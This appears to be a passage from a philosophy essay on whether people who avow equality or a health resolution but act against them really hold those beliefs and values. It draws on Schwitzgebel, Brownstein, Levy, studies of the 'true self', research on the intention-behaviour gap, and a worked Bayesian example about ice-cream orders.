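Schwitzgebel's usage might also make people complacent. If Daniel thinks he fully believes in equal respect, his behaviour in the diner should embarrass him. If he learns that he only half believes in it, he might decide that his behaviour suits his beliefs well enough. Schwitzgebel doubts that many people would reason this way, and adds that spontaneous reactions are sometimes wiser than avowals. For example, a mother who sincerely says her underachieving son will soon be a star salesman may do well to keep her private doubts.

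Gendler, Zimmerman and the philosopher Karen Jones have also raised with Schwitzgebel the worry that Daniel might become defensive if someone challenged his authority about his own beliefs. Schwitzgebel cites some evidence that people improve when others credit them with a virtue they don't fully have, and some that frank confrontation works better against prejudice. So nobody knows yet whether Schwitzgebel's way of talking would make people more honest with themselves.

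The argument is also about how to use the word "believe", since all parties could agree on everything Daniel says, feels and does and still disagree about whether he believes in equality. If the danger is that people judge themselves too kindly, the manager can guard against it by counting who makes her shortlists, whatever she calls her state of mind. The argument also assumes that the facts leave open whether someone like Daniel believes in equality, which many philosophers of mind deny.

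### Does a pattern explain anything?

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have a mental representation of it, roughly a sentence stored in the mind, that plays the right part in thought and action. On this view, there may be a hidden fact about what Juliet believes, even if her dispositions look muddled. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue that a person like her stores an egalitarian belief and a racist one in separate "fragments" of memory. She uses the egalitarian belief when she plans and speaks, and the racist one affects behaviour she controls less.

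Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum illustrate fragmentation with a mistake the philosopher David Lewis made. He believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that the nearby railway ran east to west and that the two were parallel. He could hold all three beliefs because he did not consider them together. Schwitzgebel had asked whether saying that Juliet believes both a claim and its negation adds anything but confusion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that it describes what she has stored and how her mind is organised.

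They mainly object that a list of dispositions describes Juliet's conflict without explaining it. A glass does not break just because it is fragile; something has to hit it. They argue that a disposition to undervalue an essay likewise needs a mental event to set it off, most obviously the activation of a representation. They accept that dispositions can help with prediction. If you know that someone is conscientious, you can expect him to keep up with the washing-up, but you haven't learned what goes on in his mind when he does it.

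Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite an experiment on sorting playing cards. People are faster and make fewer mistakes when asked to pick out the spades and clubs than when asked to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though these are the same cards. They attribute the difference to the form of the person's belief about the task. Someone given the second instruction sees a spade and has to translate it into "not a diamond and not a heart" before she can act. A dispositionalist can report that she is slower but, they argue, cannot explain why.

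This is good evidence that people represent instructions in a structured form. It is less clear that two stored sentences explain Juliet's behaviour. If she used only the egalitarian belief for conscious thought and speech, she should be fair when a hiring committee discusses applicants, but she isn't. Her shock at racist remarks is egalitarian even though it is spontaneous. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could add more fragments, or more rules about when she uses each one, but they would need evidence for these beyond the behaviour they want to explain.

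It may be possible to get such evidence. They predict, for example, that people will usually confirm a stored belief faster than one they must infer. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should be quicker to agree that there are eight than that there are fewer than 127. Nobody could run that test on an imaginary professor, but psychologists might adapt it for real people who avow equality and act against it.

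Schwitzgebel thinks that representationalists assume too much about how the mind is organised. In *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), a blog post that predates Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's paper, he said that cognitive science was too unsettled to justify committing to the representationalist picture. He would give up dispositionalism if scientists one day found the structure that a person has when she believes that her daughter is at school.

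Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, sets out three problems for his opponents. One is to say which representation causes a given action. Suppose the manager puts a file aside because of an unconscious belief. The belief might be that people from group B are less able, that they are slightly less able at this sort of work, or that this applicant would struggle. Many such beliefs would explain the rejection about equally well, and it seems odd to insist that exactly one of them caused it.

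A related problem is to say which of countless near-duplicate beliefs a person has stored. If you believe that there are eight planets, you also seem to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum had already answered that you store some of these and infer the rest when you need them. The last problem is to explain gradual change, since a sentence is either stored or not. Juliet might become more egalitarian over ten years without acquiring the belief on any particular day. Representationalists can reply that she may come to use a stored belief more easily and in more situations, and Schwitzgebel himself accepted in 2010 that a representation might play only part of a belief's usual role.

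The two sides disagree less about Juliet than their papers' titles suggest. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum concede that if their view is right, ordinary yes-or-no statements about belief will often fail. A dispositionalist can accept that representations help to produce Juliet's reactions, but denies that finding those representations would settle what she believes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think it would, because in their view a theory should identify belief with whatever best explains how beliefs form, combine and cause behaviour.

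A Black student choosing a class needs to know only Juliet's pattern of behaviour. Someone who wants to change that pattern also needs to know what causes it, and on this point the representationalists have the stronger argument. The in-between account alone gives no reason to expect any one of evidence, practice or removing names from files to work better on the manager than the other two.

### Is "in between" a verdict?

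Lee makes a different objection in *A Dispositional Account of Aversive Racism*, which is that Schwitzgebel won't ascribe an attitude to "aversive racists". Psychologists use this term for people who consciously endorse equality but feel less favourably towards a racial group and discriminate in subtle ways. Schwitzgebel says only that such people don't quite have one attitude or the other, and then turns to their separate dispositions.

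Lee proposes instead describing an attitude by the full spread of a person's responses. She compares two people whose average mood over several weeks is neutral. One is calm nearly all the time, and the other swings between elation and misery. Describing them by their average mood leaves out the most important difference between them. To adapt the idea to grading, suppose that two professors each give Black students two marks too few on average. One takes two marks off every Black student's essay, while the other grades nine Black students fairly and takes twenty marks off the tenth. A student would want to know which kind of professor she had, and if the pattern is stable, Lee would count it as part of the professor's attitude.

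This is more informative than "in between", but Schwitzgebel can accept most of it. Lee acknowledges that Schwitzgebel has suggested aversive racism could become an attitude in its own right once people had a familiar stereotype of it. Juliet would then be an in-between case of "believes in equality" and a clear case of an aversive racist, just as someone who is five foot eleven may be a borderline case of "tall" and a clear case of "taller than average".

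People who have to act also don't need a general verdict. An employer deciding whether the manager should keep screening applications needs to know how she is likely to treat the next hundred. Her past shortlisting rates would help with that, whereas the answer "she is in between" would not.

### From believing to valuing

Crane and Farkas doubt that the question is always whether someone like Juliet or the manager believes a factual claim. If Juliet invites only white students to special meetings after class, she may just like them more, which would be unjust but would not require any belief about intelligence. They also suggest that a person's state can fall between a belief and some other attitude, such as a liking. We might usefully describe Juliet as believing in equality but letting her likings affect her grades, or as being in two minds about ability. There may be nothing in her that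 makes one description correct and the other wrong.

Schwitzgebel also extended his account to attitudes in general in a 2013 paper, which Lee quotes. To regard your colleagues as talented, for example, is to be disposed to feel proud of working with them, to be unsurprised when they win awards and to ask them for ideas. Valuing equal treatment would presumably include being disposed to defend it, resent breaches of it, notice unequal treatment and take trouble to put it right.

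Schwitzgebel sometimes switches between believing and valuing without saying so. For example, he says he values family over work, yet he leaves home early, returns late and is more elated by his rising prestige than by his son's successes at school. He imagines his wife asking whether he really believes family is more important, and says the best answer is "kind of".

Failures count differently for beliefs and values. Each time the manager finds a strong file from group B less impressive than an equal one from group A, she departs from what we expect of someone who believes the groups are equally able. If she rejects the file, she also breaches her standard of equal treatment. But by Bilgrami's test for a commitment, she can still hold that standard if she criticises herself and tries to do better. She could therefore be somewhere between believing and disbelieving that the groups are equally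 able, yet much closer to a clear case of valuing equal treatment.

Philosophers differ on how much self-criticism should count if nothing changes. The sixteenth-century Confucian Wang Yangming held that someone who fails to treat his parents properly does not really know how he ought to treat them, and he gave no credit for good intentions. Schwitzgebel, who is more lenient, suggests that heartfelt judgements may deserve half or a quarter of the credit, especially if the person feels real guilt on acting against them. These fractions are figurative, and his theory provides no way to calculate them. It leaves people to decide which dispositions matter most to valuing something, and they may disagree.

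From what we know of the man who keeps ordering ice cream, he also differs from Juliet because his lapses are a narrow exception, even though they happen on most nights. Schwitzgebel doubts that every case of weak will is a case of in-between belief, and suggests looking at how many situations bring out the weakness and how varied its effects are. This man gives in at one time of day, in one app, usually to order the same ice cream. If he also turned down appointments at a sleep clinic and thought people who went to bed early were fools, we could fairly say he only half valued his sleep.

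Someone may also change her values by thinking about them. Crane and Farkas describe Sally, who worries about how farmers treat dairy cows but keeps buying milk. She might conclude that she never cared enough about cows to change her habits, or that she does care and will become a vegan. On most theories, one of these conclusions would be a discovery about her existing state and the other a decision to change it. Crane and Farkas think there may be no fact about whether she made a discovery or a decision. The manager could be in the same position when she sees her tally. If she says "I do care about this" and has someone remove the names from the files, she becomes more like a person who values equality, whether she was reporting a value or adopting one.

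## Do automatic reactions belong to a person's values?

When the manager sees her tally and says "I do care about this", she sides with her avowed standard against her cool reaction to group B. Philosophers disagree about whether taking sides makes the standard hers and the reaction foreign to her. They often discuss this in terms of a "real" or "deep" self, which an action must come from if it is to reflect on the person who does it. Brownstein (2015), in *Attributionism and Moral Responsibility for Implicit Bias*, gives the example of treading on a stranger's toes in a crowded subway carriage. Doing it by pure accident shows nothing about you, but doing it while shoving your way to your favourite spot by the window shows that you are inconsiderate, even if you never noticed the toes.

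### Wanting a desire to win

In 1971, Harry Frankfurt proposed an account based on desires about desires. The user's wish for ice cream is a first-order desire. His wish not to act on it is a second-order desire, because it is about which of his desires he should act on. Frankfurt held that a desire is fully a person's own when he wants it to be the one he acts on. At breakfast the user wants to act on his concern for sleep, so on this account the concern is his own, and the wish for ice cream is more like an outside force that overcame it.

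The manager hasn't noticed her coolness towards group B, so she has no desire about it either way. We can apply Frankfurt's account to her only by guessing what she would want if she noticed. She would probably want to lose the coolness, since she gets angry with colleagues who treat applicants unequally. Frankfurt's account therefore supports the avowal in both cases.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are just more desires. The user might have picked up his wish to resist ice cream from a magazine, and it isn't obvious why that wish is more his own than the wish for ice cream. A third-order desire in favour of resisting would raise the same problem. Frankfurt later answered that the series of higher-order desires can stop when a person commits wholeheartedly to one of his desires. That answer relies heavily on sincerity, which nobody doubted in either case.

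People may also identify with whichever part of themselves is more flattering. In *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias*, Frankish doubts the comforting picture in which bias belongs to an unconscious autopilot and the person is the fair-minded pilot. He suspects that all belief is unconscious. In his example, Jo sincerely says that Black people are as trustworthy as white people, but she may believe the opposite.

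Frankish thinks Jo's statement can still matter because, by making it, she commits herself to the egalitarian claim, and she may want to keep her commitments. If she has to choose between two highly recommended builders, one white and one Black, she might toss a coin so that her bias doesn't affect the choice. Frankish calls this kind of commitment a principle, and the desire to keep it willpower. So the manager's avowal could express a real principle even if she had no egalitarian belief.

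Frankish predicts that reminding people like Jo about commitment and consistency should reduce their bias, and that encouraging them to trust their gut feelings should increase it. Lai and colleagues found that an exercise in considering egalitarian values failed to reduce bias, which is some evidence against his view, though they measured test scores rather than hiring decisions.

### Judging a desire worthwhile

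Watson replaced higher-order desires with judgements about what is good. One of his examples is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racket. The player sees nothing good about doing this, so the urge isn't one of his values, even though it could move him.

The manager sees no merit in passing over applicants with equal records, so on Watson's test her coolness resembles the squash player's urge. The user's wish for ice cream is different because it reflects something he presumably values, a pleasant end to the day, though he values a night's sleep more. He goes wrong by acting on the wish against his overall judgement.

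Angela Smith also ties responsibility to a person's judgements, but she doesn't think those judgements have to be conscious. Brownstein quotes her as saying that someone with egalitarian views may still find herself taking a person's race as a reason not to hire him. If the manager treats membership of group B as a reason for doubt, on Smith's view that is the manager's own evaluation, and we can ask her to justify it. Neil Levy replies that it makes no sense to ask someone to justify an implicit racism that he has spent his life trying to eradicate.

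Levy's reply suits someone who is already fighting a bias better than it suits the manager, who hasn't noticed one. We can reasonably ask her why she rejected a particular file, but the reason she gives might not be what led her to reject it.

### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck, a boy from slave-holding Missouri, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck thinks that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm. His conscience bothers him so much that he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two armed men looking for runaways stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is white or Black. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't. He says that the man is white and lets them think there is smallpox on board to keep them away. Afterwards he feels that he has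 done wrong.

Most readers think better of Huck for his kindness to Jim, though it went against his avowed principles. If a person's avowed principles were always more his own than his unplanned reactions, that kindness would be a lapse, much like the user's ice cream. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder used the case in 1999 to argue that someone can deserve praise for acting against his own judgement.

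Huck is a particular problem for Watson's account, because he judges that he ought to give Jim up and blames his failure on a lack of courage. Frankfurt's account fits him slightly better. Later in the novel Huck writes to tell Miss Watson where Jim is, remembers how Jim looked after him on the raft, and tears up the letter, deciding that he would rather go to hell. A follower of Frankfurt could say that Huck now identifies with his loyalty to Jim, although he still thinks it wicked. But that reading doesn't fit the earlier scene, in which Huck wanted to give Jim up and found that he couldn't.

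Real people also get credit for unplanned actions. In a blog post, *Implicitness and the Self*, Brownstein mentions Wesley Autrey, who jumped onto subway tracks to protect a man who had fallen during a seizure. People who do such things often say the action came out of nowhere. But as far as anyone knows, Autrey was not acting against a principle, so Huck's case is the better test.

Huck's sympathy deserves more credit than his principle because it responds to good reasons to help Jim, who trusts him and hopes to free his own wife and children. His principle responds to a law that treats a man as property. In the manager's case, the principle deserves more credit, because it responds to applicants' records while her reaction responds to their ethnic group. Both reactions are automatic, so that can't be why Huck's deserves credit. You can admire Huck and still think that gut reactions are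 often worse than principles.

### Fitting in with the rest of a person

Arpaly and Schroeder proposed asking how well a desire fits with everything else the person believes and wants. A deeply held desire that conflicts with few others is well integrated, and on their view people deserve more praise or blame for acting on such desires. Integration is a matter of degree, and conscious judgement has no special authority. By the time the armed men appear, Huck likes Jim's company and has apologised to him for a cruel trick, so his sympathy is well integrated. His principle is too, because it fits with what the adults around him taught him.

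The manager's principle fits with her arguments, her anger and the way she judges colleagues. Her coolness toward group B is poorly integrated if it appears only when she screens files in a hurry, but it is much more a part of her if she also avoids colleagues from that group at lunch and double-checks their figures. The user wants ice cream only at one time of night. That wish may still be connected to other things he wants, such as comfort or a reward for getting through the day, but an order log can't show whether it is.

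Brownstein uses a related test based on what a person cares about. In his sense, you care about something if it matters to you in a way that affects what you feel, notice and do over time and in different situations. You can be wrong about what you care about, and you can care about something without judging it important. Brownstein says he can care what he wears to work without believing it matters very much.

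An action may also reflect a different care from the one it seems to. Jack volunteers at a soup kitchen every weekend because he cares about people in need. He meets Jill there, and the next week he goes back to impress her. His concern for the poor helped cause this visit too, since he would not have met Jill without it, but the visit reflects his interest in her. We could test this by seeing whether he still goes when Jill is away.

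The user's orders need the same check, because pressing "repeat order" might be like answering a ringing phone, which usually expresses nothing a person cares about. If he would be sorry to hear that the shop was dropping his usual flavour, that would suggest the ice cream matters to him. His annoyance in the mornings and his renewed resolutions suggest that sleep also matters to him. Brownstein quotes the philosopher Chandra Sripada (2015), who rejects the view that the deep self consists of reasoned judgements. Sripada says it is irrational to believe two things you consider incompatible, but not to care about two such things.

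Brownstein thinks biased ratings of CVs typically reflect what people care about. He cites research in which people who scored a CV lower when it had a woman's name on it were also likely to offer the applicant a lower salary and less mentoring. He would probably conclude that the relative standing of groups A and B matters to the manager, though she doesn't know it.

The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. Brownstein relies partly on findings that IAT scores are fairly stable and predict behaviour, but later reviews found a much weaker link with behaviour than the early ones did. He also infers this pattern from many separate studies of different people, which can't show that one person's bias turns up in many parts of her life. He says that long-term studies across varied situations are still needed.

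Being swayed by a stereotype also may not be the same as caring about its content. Brownstein ties caring to emotion. If you care about your dog, for example, your feelings rise and fall with how the dog is doing. If the manager cared about group A's superiority in that way, she should feel a little deflated when someone from group B outperforms everyone else. If she is only surprised and then pleased, she has probably absorbed the stereotype without caring about it.

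### Are implicit attitudes too patchy to express someone?

Levy argues that most implicit attitudes fail any reasonable test of this kind. In a 2011 paper that Brownstein quotes, Levy says that an action reflects on someone only if it comes from her overall evaluative stance. On his view, a single attitude that conflicts with that stance is unrepresentative, so people who base responsibility on the self ought to excuse the actions it causes.

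His view that implicit attitudes are "patchy endorsements", which respond to only some kinds of evidence, supports this. In *Am I A Racist?* he describes an experiment by Gregg, Seibt and Banaji in which participants learned that one unfamiliar group mostly did good things and another mostly did bad things. The researchers then told them that the two groups had been mixed up. Participants' explicit attitudes reversed, but their implicit attitudes didn't. An attitude that doesn't change after a plain correction is a poor guide to a person's current views.

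According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's page on Levy's book *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, he also holds that actions express who we are as moral agents only when we are conscious of the facts that give them their moral character. The manager didn't know that she was treating equal records unequally, so on this view her shortlists don't express who she is. The user knows what he is doing when he orders, so this condition doesn't excuse him.

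Levy allows that a long run of lapses is evidence about a person. Suppose that if you care about a friend, you have a 50 per cent chance of remembering her birthday in any normal hour. The chance of forgetting it for six such hours through bad luck is then only one in 64, so the longer you forget, the less plausible it is that you care. Likewise, the manager made too many decisions, a thousand per group, for bad luck to explain her record. But an isolated, patchy attitude would produce the same record if it affected her whenever she opened a file.

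Brownstein's main reply is that Levy assumes a person has one unified stance. He prefers Sripada's picture of the self as a "mosaic", whose parts may conflict. A Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece on Brownstein's book *The Implicit Mind* gives the example of someone who cares deeply about gender equality but also has emotional responses that link women with incompetence. The concern for equality and the emotional responses would both be parts of the mosaic. The Philosophers' Magazine's review, *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy*, also objects that an unconscious attitude may contain an offensive stance towards other people, which could reflect badly on someone's character.

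Brownstein also answers the worry that the feelings in implicit bias are too crude to belong to the self. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska thinks that emotions such as grief and gratitude can belong to the self because they involve self-awareness and reflection, but that a driver's flash of fear as the car ahead stops cannot. Brownstein replies that many emotions, including those in implicit bias, fall between these. Fear of tomorrow's chemistry test, for example, depends on understanding your situation and looking ahead, but you might not notice the fear, and you might feel it even though you know you are prepared.

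*A Patchier Picture Still* questions Levy's starting point, arguing that biases and beliefs overlap in how well they take part in inference. If they do, patchiness alone can't exclude a bias from the self without also excluding some ordinary beliefs.

Brownstein seems right that a person can be divided. Any single stance we attributed to Huck would leave out either his conscience or his loyalty to Jim. But if the self is a mosaic, the manager's principle can be part of it even if her reaction is too. In a comment on *Implicitness and the Self*, Shannon Spaulding argued that it is hard to tell which of a person's cares is more central, because people resolve conflicts between them differently in different situations. Brownstein answered that we can work out how to treat someone without knowing which is the "true" him, or even the "truer" him.

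Levy and Brownstein therefore disagree about whether the manager's shortlists reflect on her character. Neither gives a reason to think her avowal is false.

### Character, blame and value

A reaction is attributable to someone if it reflects on her character, so that words like "unfair" or "impatient" may fit her. Brownstein defends only the claim that biased behaviour is attributable in this sense. He treats it as a separate question whether others may blame her, demand an apology or penalise her.

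Whether people are to blame for a biased reaction depends partly on what they knew and could have known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on implicit bias describes how Washington and Kelly compare two egalitarians with identical psychologies, one reading CVs in 1980 and the other in 2014. Neither has heard of implicit bias, but Washington and Kelly blame only the second, because by 2014 he could and should have known about it. Jennifer Saul argues that people shouldn't be blamed for biases they are completely unaware of and have only because they live in a sexist culture. Holroyd, in *Responsibility for Implicit Bias*, describes a view on which people aren't to blame for their biases but may be to blame for doing nothing to prevent their effects.

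Control also matters to whether someone is responsible for a biased choice. In *Implicit bias and moral responsibility*, Levy discusses someone whose bias leads him to choose a man over a better-qualified woman. His choice is sexist because he failed to respond properly to her qualifications. If he was unable to do so, Levy argues, he lacked control over what made the choice sexist. But even if this excuses each of the manager's past rejections, it doesn't excuse her for ignoring the tally once she has seen it. In a comment under *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, Levy accepts that people who discover their implicit attitudes may then be obliged to do something about them.

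Joshua Glasgow thinks the answer also depends on what is at stake. In *What are we responsible for?* he says that some unbidden desires reveal hidden sides of us while others are alien to us, as implicit biases seem to be for many people. According to the Stanford entry, he holds that being alienated from an action excuses it in some cases but not in others, depending on the action's content or the harm it does. This could explain why the manager may be to blame even if her reaction is alien to her, since other people lose jobs because of it, while a user who mostly harms himself is less to blame.

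Ordinary judgements about blame don't separate these questions well. Cameron and colleagues (2010) asked people about John, who treats African Americans unfairly. Participants were more forgiving when told that his bias was unconscious than when told that it was hard to control. Brownstein points out that Cameron and colleagues asked about responsibility, punishment, blame and accountability, but not whether the behaviour reflected on John's character. People who thought John shouldn't be punished may still have thought him unfair.

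Even if a reaction reflects on someone's character and she is to blame for it, it may not show what she values, because she may not judge her own conduct by it. The manager wouldn't reproach herself for giving group B a fair share of the places. The user might miss ice cream on a night without it, but he wouldn't feel that he had let himself down.

Huck reproaches himself for protecting Jim, but then reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. So loyalty is partly a standard he judges himself by, although he would never avow it as one. An automatic reaction can therefore be a sign of a value, but showing this takes further evidence, such as how the person feels when he fails to act on the reaction.

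Levy takes a similarly mixed view of whether to call someone a racist. In *Am I A Racist?*, he reports that he shows a moderate bias on the IAT. He concludes that calling him a racist would be very misleading, given his explicit attitudes, but that he deserves some of the condemnation that the word carries.

### Whose values do observers see?

These arguments often appeal to readers' sense of what a character is really like, and psychologists have tested how people form such judgements. In 2014 George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe published experiments on the "true self", the part of a person that people regard as deepest and most authentic. Lee and Feldman repeated two of them with 803 American adults in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025), compared with 130 and 201 participants in the originals.

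In one experiment, participants read twelve short descriptions of people who had changed. Four had changed for the better, four for the worse, and four in a morally neutral way, such as by switching to a different kind of computer. Participants said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from society or other people, or from neither. In a replication, participants attributed an average of 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 of the four bad changes and 1.46 of the four neutral ones.

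The difference was much larger for some descriptions. When someone recovered from alcoholism, 65 per cent of participants attributed the change to the true self, compared with 35 per cent when someone became an alcoholic. For a police officer, the figures were 79 per cent for a good change and 50 per cent for a bad one. The pattern reversed for a boss, with 44 per cent for the good change and 59 per cent for the bad one, and there was no clear difference for a romantic partner. So people tend to attribute good changes to the true self more than bad ones, but not always.

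The other experiment tested whose idea of goodness matters. Participants read about four changes in a conservative direction, such as from atheist to religious, and four in a liberal direction, such as from sexist to egalitarian. They rated how far each person's true self had always been calling them to change. These were the average ratings in the replication, on a nine-point scale:

| Participants | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
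|---|---|---|
| Liberals (414) | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Independents (160) | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| Conservatives (218) | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Everyone read the same eight descriptions, so the differences between the rows come from the readers. The effect of politics was much larger than in 2014, rising from 0.04 to 0.35 on a 0-to-1 measure of explained variance. The first experiment's effect of good versus bad changes fell from 0.39 to 0.20. Lee and Feldman had expected a cleaner test of the political effect because they let people call themselves independents, while the original study made everyone choose between liberal and conservative.

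Chambers (2025) judged the study a successful replication in an independent assessment, *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*. One reviewer, Sergio Barbosa, was surprised that the first experiment's results depended on which fixed set of descriptions people read, and suggested that full randomisation might have avoided this. Lee and Feldman also mention earlier studies by other teams that found the same tendency across cultures and age groups.

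These experiments are about people who change, whereas the manager and the user are in conflict with themselves. Another of the 2014 experiments is closer to their situation, though Lee and Feldman did not repeat it. It described a Christian man who believed that homosexuality was wrong but was attracted to other men. Every participant read about the same belief and the same attraction, but those who disapproved of homosexuality were less likely to regard the attraction as part of his true self.

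*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (2015) reports five further experiments on related judgements, including what a person values, whether he has shown weakness of will and whether he deserves blame. Earlier research had found that these judgements depend on whether the observer approves of what the person does, and the new experiments suggest that beliefs about the true self explain why.

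### Judging someone else's real values

Suppose two colleagues know everything the manager has said about equality and have both seen her tally. One says that she really values equality but has a regrettable bias. The other says that her talk is superficial and the shortlists show what she is really like. The experiments suggest that each may only be seeing in her what he himself approves of, even if he feels he has discovered her true character. The same could happen with the user. A doctor might say that the user really values his health, while a friend who hates diets might say that the user really values pleasure and has let other people make him feel guilty about it.

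When observers with the same facts disagree in line with their own values, an observer's confidence is poor evidence that he is right. But people may still have real values, and some claims about those values may be right. Participants knew almost nothing about the people in the descriptions, and an observer with years of detailed evidence might rely less on his own opinions. The average ratings of liberals and conservatives also differed by less than two points on a nine-point scale.

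The experiments also weaken arguments from Huckleberry Finn that rely on readers' sense of who Huck really is. Modern readers hate slavery, so they would be inclined to see Huck's sympathy for Jim as his real self whether or not it was. A slaveholder might have seen Huck's conscience as his real self and blamed the sympathy on bad company. Evidence that the sympathy is Huck's own has to come from how he feels and acts towards Jim throughout the novel. The experiments do less to weaken the claim that his sympathy deserves more credit than his principle, because credit is supposed to depend on which side is good.

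An observer can test his judgment of the manager by imagining her opposite, a manager who sincerely says that group A deserves preference and defends the idea to her colleagues, but shortlists equally from both groups without noticing. He might say that the egalitarian manager really values equality because of what she avows, and that her opposite really values it too because of what she does. Unless he can point to another difference between them, such as how each reacts to seeing her own tally, he is probably just crediting both managers with the value he prefers.

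## Does breaking a health commitment show that a person does not hold it?

The user has ordered ice cream on 22 of the past 30 nights. How strongly this suggests that he does not hold his resolution depends on how often people break resolutions they still hold. Psychologists call the mismatch between what people intend and what they do the intention–behaviour gap, and they have measured it mostly for health behaviour such as exercise and medical screening.

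### How often do people do what they intend?

In 2002 Paschal Sheeran reviewed studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening. Prestwich (2015) reports that, across these studies, a median of 47 per cent of people who intended to act did not, and a median of 7 per cent of people who did not intend to act did.

Failing to act is therefore weak evidence that someone did not intend to act. About 93 per cent of people without the intention failed to act, compared with 47 per cent of people with it, a ratio of about two to one. Acting was much stronger evidence of an intention, because 53 per cent of people with the intention acted, compared with 7 per cent of people without it, a ratio of nearly eight to one.

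Later research has found similar results. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, conclude that people carry out their intentions about half the time. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, cite a meta-analysis in which 46 per cent of people who intended to be physically active did not follow through. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, combined 92 studies with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and exercising, so intentions explained about 17 per cent of the variance. In *From Intention to Enactment*, a study of Chinese undergraduates, more than a third of those who intended to exercise regularly did not report doing so later. Those who did had firmer plans, stronger exercise habits and stronger intentions.

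A correlation between intentions and behaviour does not show that intentions cause behaviour, since people may intend to do what they already do. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, therefore collected 47 experiments that strengthened some participants' intentions and compared their later behaviour with a control group's. A medium-to-large change in intentions produced only a small-to-medium change in behaviour (0.36 standard deviations).

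Most of these studies are about starting to do something, whereas the user has to stop, which may be harder. Sheeran and Webb report that intentions predict habitual behaviour less well, because a familiar time or place can set off the habit before the person thinks about it. People also tend to make resolutions when they are calm or full, without allowing for how they will feel when they are hungry. And when they want one thing but think they should do another, they sometimes justify indulging themselves.

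Research on "if-then" plans suggests that many people who fail at a health goal do hold it. In such a plan, a person decides in advance what to do at a particular moment, such as "If it is ten o'clock and I want something sweet, then I will make tea." Across 94 studies, people who made these plans did better by 0.65 standard deviations than people who only had the goal. Because the plan doesn't give people a new reason to care about their health, those it helps presumably had the goal already and were having trouble acting on it.

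Other apparent failures may be changes of mind. Jekauc and colleagues point out that researchers often measure an intention once and assume it lasts. In one study they cite, which measured people's intentions to be active every day, 71 per cent of the variance came from changes in each person's intentions over time, and the rest from differences between people. Someone who meant on Monday to exercise on Friday may no longer mean to by Friday. The user renews his resolution in the mornings, but we don't know whether he still holds it at eleven at night.

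Jekauc and colleagues also warn against applying group results to one person. A 50% failure rate in a group could mean that everyone fails half the time or that half the people fail every time. So we can't tell from the research how often this man would order ice cream if he were still committed to giving it up.

### What do implicit measures of health attitudes add?

An indirect measure might show that the user likes sweets more than he admits. For food, adding such measures to what people say seems to improve predictions of their choices a little. *Effects of pairing health warning labels with energy-dense snack foods* reports an online experiment with nearly 1,200 people. Their choices correlated at 0.40 with their explicit attitudes to snacks and fruit, and at 0.19 with their implicit attitudes. Explicit attitudes alone therefore explained about 16 per cent of the variance in choices,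 and adding implicit attitudes raised this to about 18 per cent.

The evidence that implicit attitudes help predict behaviour is weaker for exercise. In *A longitudinal study on how implicit attitudes and explicit cognitions synergistically influence physical activity intention and behavior*, implicit attitudes did not improve predictions of people's activity after one month or after three. But with fewer than 250 participants, the study had only about an even chance of detecting an improvement as small as the one for snacks, even at one month. *Factors determining implicit attitudes toward sports and exercise* cites earlier work for the opposite view, that implicit attitudes have predictive power of their own. Overall, the results resemble those for race, where implicit measures also added little to self-report.

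A small average effect could hide a larger one in people who are tired or distracted. Wilhelm Hofmann, Malte Friese and their colleagues tested this in 2007 and 2008 and found that automatic evaluations guided eating and drinking more when people had little attention or self-control to spare. In some of these experiments, participants first did a task that required self-control. Sheeran and Webb report that after such a task, people's intentions to limit how much they ate or drank no longer predicted how much they consumed.

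Whether this replicates is uncertain, partly because the experiments rely on "ego depletion", the idea that using self-control on one task leaves less of it for the next. Sheeran and Webb note that researchers dispute the size and meaning of that effect, and Carter and colleagues concluded from a 2015 meta-analysis that self-control does not seem to depend on a limited resource.

Other studies avoid this problem by comparing people who already differ in self-control. Several have found that people who do worse on laboratory tests of mental control are less successful at carrying out their intentions. The research on race gave mixed results on whether indirect measures predict behaviour better when people have less control over it. The user's liking for sweets plausibly has more influence at eleven at night than at noon, but the evidence is too weak to say how much more.

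Even a perfect measure of how much he likes ice cream would not contradict him, because he said he had resolved to stop ordering it, not that he disliked it.

### How much should a week of orders change our minds?

Suppose, to invent some figures, that people who still hold a resolution like his order sweets on half of evenings, and that people who have given it up order on 80 per cent. One week he orders on five evenings out of seven. The evidence for "given up" over "still committed" is the ratio between the chances of that record in each case:

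(0.8⁵ × 0.2²) / (0.5⁵ × 0.5²) = 0.0131 / 0.0078 ≈ 1.7

If an observer was 90 per cent confident beforehand that the man was committed, the odds were 9 to 1. Dividing by 1.7 leaves about 5.4 to 1, or 84 per cent, so the observer should still think he is probably committed, although he broke the resolution on five of the seven evenings. The two good evenings offset much of the effect of the five bad ones because an evening without ice cream favours "still committed" by 2.5 to 1, while an evening with it favours "given up" by only 1.6 to 1.

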